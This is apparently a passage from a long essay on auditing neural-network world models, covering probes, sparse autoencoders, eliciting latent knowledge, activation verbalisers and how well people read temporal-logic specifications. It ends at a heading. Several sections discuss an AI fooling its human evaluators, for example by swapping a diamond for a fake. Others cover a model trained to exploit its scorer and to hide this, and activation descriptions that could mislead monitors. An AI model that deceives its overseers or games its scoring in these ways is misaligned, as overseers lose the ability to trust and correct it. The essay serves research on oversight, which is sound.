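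Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagree with the original diagnosis. They examined the random-walk network's activations and argue that its map is fine but that the network sometimes gets the taxi's position wrong. For each intersection $v$ they computed a direction $u_v$, the average activation when the taxi is there minus the overall average. With these directions they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections at least nine times out of ten.

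To test whether the network uses the directions, they "teleported" the taxi. They stopped it at an intersection $X$, one move from its destination, and edited the activations to say that it was at $T$, which is also one move away but needs a different turn:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X.$$

With the edit, the network chose the correct turn for $T$ in 93 per cent of 200 trials. It never did so without an edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time when the edit used the direction of a random intersection. The researchers also found a "goal compass", a set of activations that encode the bearing of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but could seldom reach distant places.

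The network makes illegal turns because its intersection directions overlap. It has 4,516 of them, mostly squeezed into 244 dimensions. (Interpretability researchers call this *superposition*.) Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for another can dominate. The network then gives a turn that is legal somewhere else. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data and 5.4 per cent of the states in the test that produced the tangled map. Mistaking one intersection for another is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

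When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's representation of the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success on the hardest detour test rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, and the score for allowing the same continuations from the same place rose from 52 to 69. Losing its place is clearly part of the network's problem, but more than a quarter of the detour rides failed even with this correction. Their description of the map as "highly faithful" also seems generous for the streets, because a probe given an intersection and a turn picked the correct next intersection 89 per cent of the time.

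Their defence covers only the random-walk network. By the same measure, they could reliably identify just 13 per cent of intersections in a network trained on shortest routes and 17 per cent in one trained on routes with traffic. The original conclusion still looks right for the networks that gave the most direct routes.

Someone trying to fix the network needs to know whether it has a bad map or misreads a good one, although the difference matters little to a taxi passenger. Misreading calls for more training on long, difficult journeys, which wouldn't necessarily repair a bad map.

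### Orbits without gravity

In a similar physics study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

Newton's law says that a planet of mass $m_1$ at distance $r$ from a sun of mass $m_2$ feels a force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. If the network had learned this law, it ought to pick up forces easily from a few examples. The researchers gave it further training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and had software search for a formula that matched its answers. In five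 different samples the software found five different formulas, including

$$F\propto\cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big),$$

which doesn't mention distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The researchers call their general method an *inductive bias probe*. It trains the network a little on many small made-up tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, then checks whether the network gives the same answer for inputs that share a state. Despite its name, it doesn't read activations. On Othello, a network that had learned to predict moves scored 0.703 out of 1 on this check and an untrained one scored 0.708, so learning the game had not made the network more likely to treat two routes to the same board alike. It did tend to group different boards that allow the same next moves, much as the taxi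 network grouped its intersections, and training to predict the next move rewards that grouping.

People often want a scientific model to help with new questions, and this method has the advantage of testing for that. But it tests how a network learns, so it could miss the right quantity if the network contains it in a form that a little extra training fails to reach.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to choices in the set-up. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training it represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, a linear fit from the network's representations of those symbols to the coordinates gave an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely will struggle to compute distances and the forces that depend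 on them.

They trained new networks on plain numbers, with some noise added to the past positions so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions each network could see. Newton's law needs only two. If $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $\Delta t$ is a short time step,

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

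where $GM$ is the strength of the sun's gravity. In a network that saw two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the shape of the orbit with about 0.9. In one that saw 100 positions, it was the other way round: about 0.998 for the shape of the orbit and 0.9 for the force. Liu and colleagues conclude that the second network works like the astronomer Johannes Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the past and continuing along it.

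That reading is plausible, but the evidence comes from probes, which show what can be decoded from the networks but not whether the networks use it. An auditor who had probed only for the description that scored 0.9 could easily have taken that score as confirmation that the network relies on it, when the researchers report that it relies on the other description.

The ellipse-fitting network predicted better because a long history averages out noise, so a developer who selects for accuracy would choose it. It would work well for planets, but if a spacecraft fires its engine, the ellipse through its earlier positions no longer applies, while Newton's law needs only an extra term for the thrust.

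### Language models

Large language models show similar gaps. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it treated them consistently only 21 per cent of the time.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that people who could fully read and edit an advanced AI's world model wouldn't need to read its plans or values as well. They could use the concepts they found there to specify what the AI should aim for. This works only if the world model is a single thing that people can find, and the essay cites evidence against that in current systems. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly but didn't mention the tower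 when asked about Rome. The essay predicts that more capable systems will connect their knowledge, because seemingly unrelated facts often bear on each other. That may be right, but an auditor can't assume that any particular model has done this.

Attackers can also exploit inconsistencies. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) found that text-based world models fail on many adversarial cases.

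### Features nobody chose in advance

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. If nobody has heard of the upstream gate, nobody will train a probe for it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and it needs no labels. In its basic form it computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d,$$

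where $f$ lists how strongly each feature is active, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the activations, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. (The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise longer directions would let the autoencoder shrink $f$ for free.)

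The second term matters because different combinations of features can produce the same activation. Suppose the reservoir's network packs three features into two dimensions: rain at $(1,0)$, the gate at $(-0.5,0.87)$ and snowmelt at $(-0.5,-0.87)$. On a rainy day the activation is $(1,0)$. Rain at strength 1 reproduces this exactly, but so does rain at strength 2 with the gate and snowmelt at 1 each, because the three directions sum to zero. The second term is $\lambda$ for rain alone and $4\lambda$ for the combination, so training favours rain alone.

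The autoencoder's features come without labels. To label one, researchers collect the inputs on which it is most active, and a person or a language model suggests what those inputs have in common. A good label should predict when the feature is active on new inputs, and strengthening the feature should change the output in the expected way. Labels can still be wrong. If the gate opened only at night, the examples would fit "gate open" and "sudden rise after dark" equally well.

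Scientists have begun to use sparse autoencoders to study models of nature. In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou trained these on ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, and found thousands of features that match known biology, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Individual neurons matched far less of it. The paper on Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on genomes, reports features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, and for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes.

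In a December 2025 preprint, Theodore MacMillan and Nicholas Ouellette found features for tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers and sea ice in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model. When they altered the cyclone feature, the forecast hurricanes changed in physically sensible ways. This is evidence that GraphCast uses the feature, whereas a match between a feature and a textbook concept shows only that the concept can be decoded from the model. Neither kind of result shows that a model's picture of the atmosphere is coherent, just as the taxi networks' excellent representations of single intersections did not mean they had a coherent map of the city.

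Sparse autoencoders have done less well on practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features for classification on 113 datasets, including hard cases with few or mislabelled examples. The features sometimes did better than ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods didn't consistently improve results. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple linear probe detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did, especially on kinds of request it hadn't been trained on. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

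In both studies the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples, and those are the conditions in which a probe should do best. The results are weaker evidence about searching for the unknown, and the DeepMind team still thought sparse autoencoders were useful for exploring. In the reservoir's network, a sparse autoencoder might find a feature that is active on a few dozen days when the water rose faster than rain alone could account for. Someone would still have to ask whoever manages the river upstream to learn that the gate had opened on those days.

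## Translating a network's concepts into human ones

Once an auditor has found a quantity inside a network, someone still has to work out what it means, and there may be no human word for it. An *ontology* is the set of concepts in which a person or a model describes the world. The reservoir's operators think about rain, snowmelt and the gate. Their network only has to forecast the water level, so it might compute one number for everything that flows in:

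$$q = \text{rain} + \text{snowmelt} + \text{gate}.$$

That is enough for a good forecast, but nobody can tell from $q = 20$ whether the gate is open or a cloudburst has hit the valley. A second network might compute $u = n + g$ and $v = n - g$, where $n$ is the natural inflow and $g$ is the flow through the gate. Nobody at the dam uses either quantity, but an auditor who identified both could recover the gate's flow as $(u-v)/2$. So people can sometimes translate an unfamiliar ontology, but a large network may compute thousands of such quantities, with no labels to explain what they mean.

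### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem through an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor takes the camera's video so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they rate highest.

Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to judge by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a perfect fake would look fine. But the predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly without representing the swap somewhere in its calculations. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report such information honestly. (More cameras would help, but only until the AI finds a plan that fools those too.)

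The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and converts it into human terms.
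- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

Let $y_i$ be the truth in case $i$ and $h_i$ the answer that people gave. Training counts disagreements with $h_i$, because people have nothing else to compare with. If the predictor is always right, the two totals over $N$ cases are

$$\text{translator: } \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1[y_i \ne h_i], \qquad \text{simulator: } \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1[h_i \ne h_i] = 0.$$

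If people label 1,000 easy cases perfectly, both reporters match every label, so training favours neither. If people get three cases wrong, the translator disagrees with those three labels while the simulator matches them all, so training favours the simulator. When the perfect fake appears, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

### Eight remedies and how each could fail

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game. One side proposes a training method, and the other looks for any conceivable world in which the method would produce the human simulator.

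| Remedy | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Have a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results | The reporter simulates a person who checks for every trick people could invent. It still misses tricks that rely on physics nobody knows. |
| Use AI assistants to extend human science, so that people can label harder cases | Training a predictor may be a much cheaper way to gain some kinds of knowledge than doing science, so people fall behind. |
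| Search for the changes to people's own model of the world that make it predict best | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people can't use it to answer the question. |
| Penalise complicated reporters, because the simulator needs a whole model of a person | A bigger predictor needs a longer dictionary, while the model of a person stays the same size. |
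| Penalise slow reporters | Simulating a person may still be quicker than translating, unless the training questions are very hard for people to reason through. |
| Penalise reporters that wait for the predictor's last step, the finished video | A robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal. The reporter can already tell that people will think the diamond is safe, and answers early. |
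| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, because the simulator needs only the video | The reporter stores a short description of the right predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other. |
| Penalise answers that are inconsistent from one case to another | The reporter learns to pass every consistency check that people can apply. |

The third failure is the clearest case of the ontology problem. Christiano and colleagues think the most likely mismatch is that the predictor's calculations don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

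These failures are conceivable rather than observed, which makes them much weaker evidence against a method. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose to count conceivable failures, because a method that works on today's systems could break on more capable ones with little warning. They also think some of the counterexamples are shaky. For instance, nobody has shown that a reporter can cheat on consistency checks more easily than it can translate. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent.

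### Progress on eliciting knowledge

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved part of the pessimistic case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the people evaluating an AI are always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. Then any training method that judges the AI only by its performance may produce one that simulates its evaluators. If the evaluators make mistakes during training that follow a pattern the AI can learn, every fully capable AI will simulate its evaluators.

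The first result shows only what may happen, not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI, or that favour one kind of reporter for reasons other than its answers, as several of the remedies do. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty they prove exists even without an ontology mismatch.

Experiments have been more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes could often still extract the right answer from the activations. On questions harder than those used to fit the probes, the best method recovered 75 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how well it separated true statements from false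 ones. ELK requires this kind of generalisation from easy to hard questions. But the researchers planted the errors themselves, and the questions covered things people already have words for, such as sums.

### Whether good models share concepts

Translation would be much easier if all good models of the world ended up with roughly the same concepts. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the researcher John Wentworth has done the most to develop, is that they do, because the useful concepts are features of the world rather than of the mind describing it.

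Suppose five rain gauges stand in the valley above the reservoir. Their readings $x_1,\dots,x_5$ rise and fall together because they all depend on the storm, $S$. Once we know how heavy the storm is, one gauge tells us nothing more about the others:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_5 \mid S) = \prod_{i=1}^{5} P(x_i \mid S).$$

The information about the storm is also redundant, because we could lose any one gauge and still estimate $S$ from the rest. We have good reason to expect a network that must predict the gauges with little computation to compute something like $S$, as meteorologists do. We have less reason to expect it to represent the upstream gate separately if the gate affects only one gauge.

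*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives an engineering reason to expect an AI's world model to store its concepts in a consistent format. The AI's planner has to be able to look up any fact, since prices or the weather might matter to almost any goal. Someone who worked out the format could read all the concepts at once.

Some evidence suggests that models converge on similar representations. The seven language models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on Othello all represented the board. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that better language models are more like vision models in which things they represent as similar. But the alignment score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open how much of the remainder is noise. Language models also learn from human writing, so they probably pick up many human concepts, but that is little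 evidence about a network trained on gauge readings.

A study of the chess program AlphaZero is more relevant, because AlphaZero learned without human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from it that seemed to be missing from human play, and showed example positions to four grandmasters. All four then did better on new positions that used the same concepts. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people can sometimes learn new concepts from a machine.

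The orbit experiments suggest the opposite. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the same planets, but one represented forces and another represented the shapes of orbits, depending on how much of the past each received as input. This shows that accurate prediction doesn't determine which concepts a network uses, though it isn't evidence of alien concepts, since both descriptions are natural to a physicist. Fact editing also raises doubts about whether language models represent knowledge in a consistent format, since changing a fact about cheese doesn't change the model's output about particular kinds of cheese.

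### Building a readable model from the start

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposes to avoid translation by building a world model that is readable from the start. It would have no agent attached, and people would study it as they would a huge, well-organised codebase. They might use it to work out how to align AI or enhance human intelligence.

People understand complicated things in layers. We explain a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells, and each step is simple enough to hold in mind once we have understood the ones before. Ruthenis infers from this that the world itself is layered. The shortest complete description of the world should then be layered too, because a good compression program stores each shared pattern only once. So the plan is to compress a large body of data as far as possible.

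The shortest description might use a language nobody can read. Ruthenis's answer is to measure length in a language people do read, such as Python, and to charge for defining any new one:

$$\min_{L,\,M}\; |L|_{\text{Python}} + |M|_{L}.$$

Here $M$ is the world model, $L$ is the language it uses, and the bars denote length. Choosing a neural network would make the total very large, because every parameter adds to it. The orbit network had 109 million parameters, while Newton's law takes one line. If the shortest definition of $L$ is a chain of simple steps, a person could start from Python and learn the new terms in order.

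Ruthenis splits the work into three parts:

- *Abstraction-learning* finds the high-level concept behind a given set of low-level variables. Ruthenis considers its theory well developed.
- *"Truesight"* recognises a known concept when it turns up in different variables, as when text on a newspaper's front page refers to different things each day. It doesn't yet have a formal definition.
- *Dataset assembly* sorts raw data into comparable samples so that learning can begin. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas for this.

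The second and third parts also depend on each other, because the software can't recognise concepts it hasn't learned, and it can't learn them without sorted examples. Ruthenis still guesses that the whole project could take three to five years.

A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic writing of programs from examples, replied that this would require a revolution in the field. Researchers have used layered representations for decades, and the commenter couldn't see what new tool would bring about such a change. Ruthenis answered that a new line of theory can make an old problem easy, but kept the detailed reasons private.

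Another commenter argued that a world model needs an agent to decide what is worth knowing, because there is endless detail to study, such as the wrinkles in shirts. Ruthenis would instead have people decide this by choosing the data. Others worried that an accurate model of the world would contain models of dangerous agents, or that someone would attach the finished model to an agent. Ruthenis takes both risks seriously, and proposes leaving agents out of the data and sharing the most powerful methods only with trusted people.

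The premise that the shortest description will be readable seems to me the weakest. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code produce programs that are notoriously hard to follow, and Ruthenis expects some of the same difficulty here.

Christiano and colleagues also point out that a model of low-level physics can be very short and still contain an enormous number of variables. A short, readable program for atoms would have no variable for diamonds, so people would still have to identify the diamond among its variables.

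### Turning a network into a formula

Physicists have a more modest method that already works in some cases. Miles Cranmer and colleagues set it out in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). For planets, it goes like this:

1. Train a network whose structure separates the quantities of interest. One small network, $\phi$, takes two bodies and outputs the force between them. Fixed arithmetic then adds up the forces and gives each body's acceleration:

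$$\mathbf a_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j \ne i} \phi(\mathbf r_j - \mathbf r_i,\, m_i,\, m_j).$$

2. Isolate $\phi$ by feeding it many pairs of bodies and recording its outputs.
3. Search for a short formula that reproduces those outputs. *Symbolic regression* software does this by altering and combining formulas, and keeps the ones that are most accurate for their length.
4. Put the formula in place of $\phi$ and test it on new data.

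Suppose $\phi$ gives forces of 12, 3 and 0.75 at distances of 1, 2 and 4. The formula $12/r^2$ fits all three, but so does

$$12 - 9(r-1) + 2.625(r-1)(r-2).$$

At a distance of 8, the first formula gives about 0.19 and the second gives 59.25. The search would select the first because it is shorter, and a new measurement would confirm the choice.

Isolating the right quantity can be harder than finding the formula. A network with several internal outputs might compute $f_x+f_y$ and $f_x-f_y$ instead of the force components $f_x$ and $f_y$, because later layers can undo the mixing. Cranmer and colleagues penalised the network for using many outputs. In simulations with known forces, the few outputs that remained were mixtures of the true components, and the software could usually recover the force law.

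Pablo Lemos and colleagues then applied the method to 30 years of real data on the Sun, planets and large moons in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). The software found Newton's law of gravitation, and the network inferred the bodies' masses, which it had not been given. But the researchers had designed the network around the human concepts of bodies and forces. They had also built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network had no such structure, and a similar search found no consistent law in it.

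The method can still find things its users didn't expect. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2025), Wentao Yu and colleagues tracked particles floating in an ionised gas. They chose the concepts in advance, designing their network to separate the forces between particles from drag and from the effects of the surroundings. The network predicted the motion with an $R^2$ above 0.99, and the forces it learned contradicted common assumptions about how a particle's size affects its electric charge and how quickly the force fades with distance. As a check, the researchers worked out the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the results agreed.

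A formula extracted from a network rarely reproduces it exactly. Cranmer and colleagues extracted a formula from a network that predicted the density of dark matter. Within the range of the training data, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. Outside that range, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.089. Some of what the formula left out was evidently specific to the training data, so leaving it out made the formula more accurate than the network outside that range.

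In other cases, the translation leaves out something important. Suppose the reservoir's network predicts hourly changes in level, and its predictions have a variance of 32. An auditor finds that inflow minus release matches them on 995 days in 1,000. On the other five days the gate is open and the formula is off by 8. The average squared error is $5\times 64/1000 = 0.32$, so the formula explains 99 per cent of the variation even though it omits the gate. An auditor should look at the largest disagreements as well as the average. If the operators keep using the network after the auditor approves the formula, they are relying on something nobody has audited. They could instead use the formula itself, or prove a limit on how far the network can depart from it.

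### Descriptions in plain language

Formulas are better suited to describing forces than a language model's beliefs about its user. To study such beliefs, researchers now train one language model to describe another's activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a model that answers questions about activations. The researcher writes a question containing placeholder symbols, and software inserts the activations at those positions.

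A question can suggest its own answer, and an auditor may not know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the question altogether. Their system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. A *verbaliser* turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation $\hat h$. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers report as

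$$\text{fraction of variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this score requires the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another language model.

The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before anything in the prompt hinted at it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the reply.

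They also tested AI auditors on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the program scoring its answers, and to hide that it did so. Auditors with the descriptions could find the hidden motive without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't help. When auditors could search the documents that had taught the model about those flaws, a plain text search worked just as well.

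### Checking the descriptions

Some claims are easy to check because they concern the text the model was reading, and many of these are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for the Opus 4.6 system, 64 per cent of claims about the general theme were plausible, but only 24 per cent of claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several points in the text.

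Editing the descriptions gives stronger evidence. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This suggests the original description had captured a plan the model was using.

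A good reconstruction score is much weaker evidence. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to train one system on ordinary summaries and another on deliberately false ones. The scores were almost the same (0.70 and 0.68), although 99.3 per cent of the second system's claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, and that word carries much of the information the reconstructor needs.

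*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out misleading descriptions. Suppose the verbaliser writes "snow" whenever it should write "gate", and vice versa. If the reconstructor swaps the words back, the score doesn't change, but everyone who reads the descriptions is misled.

Denamganaï therefore tested whether the descriptions help a judge pick a true account of a conversation from several false ones that differ in a detail or two. The result is a gain over guessing without evidence:

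$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

If the floor is 25 per cent and a judge scores 34 per cent, the gain is $9/75$ of the possible improvement, or 12 per cent. When a language-model judge read descriptions of a model's activations, its gain was 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Google's Gemma. The same judge gained 92 to 100 per cent from reading the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, but this is less useful to an auditor who already has the transcript.

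The describing model could also be drawing on its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, taught a model facts about invented people and asked two earlier kinds of describer to read them from its activations, but neither got any right. When the researchers instead taught the facts to the describer and not to the model it was reading, it answered correctly 12 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the question and method. The same doubt applies to the hidden-motive test, because the verbaliser there started as a copy of the model with the motive.

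Auditors want to know when to distrust an oracle's answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that an oracle's stated numerical confidence gave no useful signal. Checking whether twenty sampled answers agreed worked better, and having the oracle score a list of possible answers worked best, but that requires the auditor to know the possibilities in advance. Auditors also can't assume a concept is absent because an oracle doesn't mention it, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

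The descriptions would be most valuable for facts that don't appear in any transcript. Denamganaï tested one such case, in which a hint in the prompt sometimes caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

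## How well people check formal models by reading them

Even when a model is readable, either because a translation worked or because a language model wrote it as a program, people still have to find its mistakes. Understanding every line is not enough, because the model as a whole can permit something nobody intended.

Take a dam whose operators want a red warning lamp to blink. An engineer writes this rule:

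$$G\big(\text{red}\rightarrow (X\,\neg\text{red}\;\wedge\;X\,X\,\text{red})\big).$$

The notation is *linear temporal logic*, which describes events step by step. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step", so the rule is that whenever the lamp is on, it must be off one step later and on again the step after that. A lamp that never comes on also satisfies this rule, because the rule requires nothing until the lamp is on. Someone reading quickly will probably miss this and conclude that the lamp blinks forever.

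In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues gave this formula to people who had studied the logic, replacing the dam's lamp with a light on a panel. Several answered that the light would blink forever. The project began after two of the researchers watched a roboticist introduce the logic at a colloquium and make a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

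### Common misreadings

The surveys covered students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had seen the logic before. When translating formulas into English, the students got 23 or 24 per cent wrong, depending on the year, and the researchers got 15 per cent wrong. When translating English into formulas, the students got 47 per cent wrong in both years and the researchers got 28 per cent wrong. Reading formulas therefore seems easier than writing them, which should help auditors, although these formulas were only a few symbols long.

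In English, "the gate stays shut until an inspector arrives" can be true even if no inspector ever comes, but in the logic, "until" guarantees that one will. Half the students in one survey missed this when reading formulas. Someone who made the same mistake when checking a world model could miss that a proof relies on an inspection nobody has scheduled.

The most common mistake people made when writing formulas was leaving out the "always" operator, $G$. Without it, a rule that the outlet opens whenever the water is high applies only to the first step, so the controller could keep the outlet closed during high water for the rest of the year and still satisfy the rule.

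### An experiment with capture the flag

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell what a whole set of rules permits. The 62 participants included members of the public and people from research groups in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving things about them. After a tutorial and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60.

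Each case showed the start of a grid game of capture the flag, with rules for the blue team's movements in *signal temporal logic*, a version of the notation with numbers and time limits. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. The rules were valid only if every route that obeyed them would win. For example, if the rules required blue to avoid red only from step 5 onwards, blue could obey them and still lose at step 3. Participants had to say whether the rules were valid, allowed a loss, or were impossible to obey.

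On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

That person would also have approved every dangerous set of rules. Participants tended to approve too, giving mostly correct answers on valid cases and mostly wrong answers on cases that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. An auditor needs to know whether blue can lose, which one winning route doesn't show. When the researchers reanalysed the data from Greenman and colleagues, they again found that people had more difficulty with sequences that broke a formula.

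Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they too were very confident whether right or wrong. The reviewers' confidence would therefore have given a manager very little help in deciding which approvals to recheck.

The rules appeared in one of three formats: the raw formula, an indented version in English words, or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only difficulty. In an earlier study described by Siu and colleagues, students learning the specification language Z recognised its symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63 per cent of the time.

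People who publish on temporal logic often assume that it is readable. Researchers found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic specifications. Three cited some social science in support, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

The 45 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to real audits. The game was abstract and new to everyone, the training was brief, and nobody had help from AI tools. Only 13 participants counted as familiar with formal methods, and even they may rarely check specifications by hand. Auditors with more training and better tools might do better, but they would also have much more to read. The longest set of rules in the game had only 49 symbols, and a model of a hospital would be far longer.

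### Attempts to make reading easier

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, used a similar game with two possible answers, valid or invalid. Two of the groups had to work through examples before answering. Participants had to draw one route that obeyed the rules and lost before answering "invalid", or three that obeyed the rules and won before answering "valid". One of these two groups got automatic feedback on whether its routes obeyed the rules. A control group drew nothing.

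The group with feedback scored 67 per cent, the group without it 66 and the control group 62. These differences were not significant, and drawing roughly doubled the time people took. Guessing would give 50 per cent here, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier 45. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules this time, so the bias towards approval may depend on how researchers set up the task.

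Without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes people drew broke the rules. But people who drew correct routes didn't always reach the correct verdict. When the rules were invalid, people who wrongly approved them were more likely than those who rejected them to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. That makes sense, because three routes can obey the rules and win while a fourth loses.

One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, which is a good way to look for the fourth route. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

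They also point out that a computer could have checked these cases, because winning is easy to define. Winning stood in for wishes that are harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". In a real audit, a verifier would check for the harms that someone has already formalised. People would have to look for the rest, which is probably harder than the game.

Changing the layout of formulas may help people understand them. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) splits long formulas into a hierarchy of shorter ones. People answered questions about the hierarchical version more accurately, and in 47 seconds on average instead of 78. But the study excluded people with low scores, and the two versions weren't equivalent, so some of the improvement may come from easier content.

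*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to explain which part of a written requirement each part of a formula expresses. Only a test on people can show whether these explanations help, since the plain-English format in the capture-the-flag study also sounded useful. The test also has to measure understanding. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), carried out at Bosch, all 13 participants agreed that explanations of a verifier's counterexamples made them more confident that they understood the problem. Given the results on overconfidence, their answers are weak evidence that they did understand it.

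### Transparent models and an odd apartment

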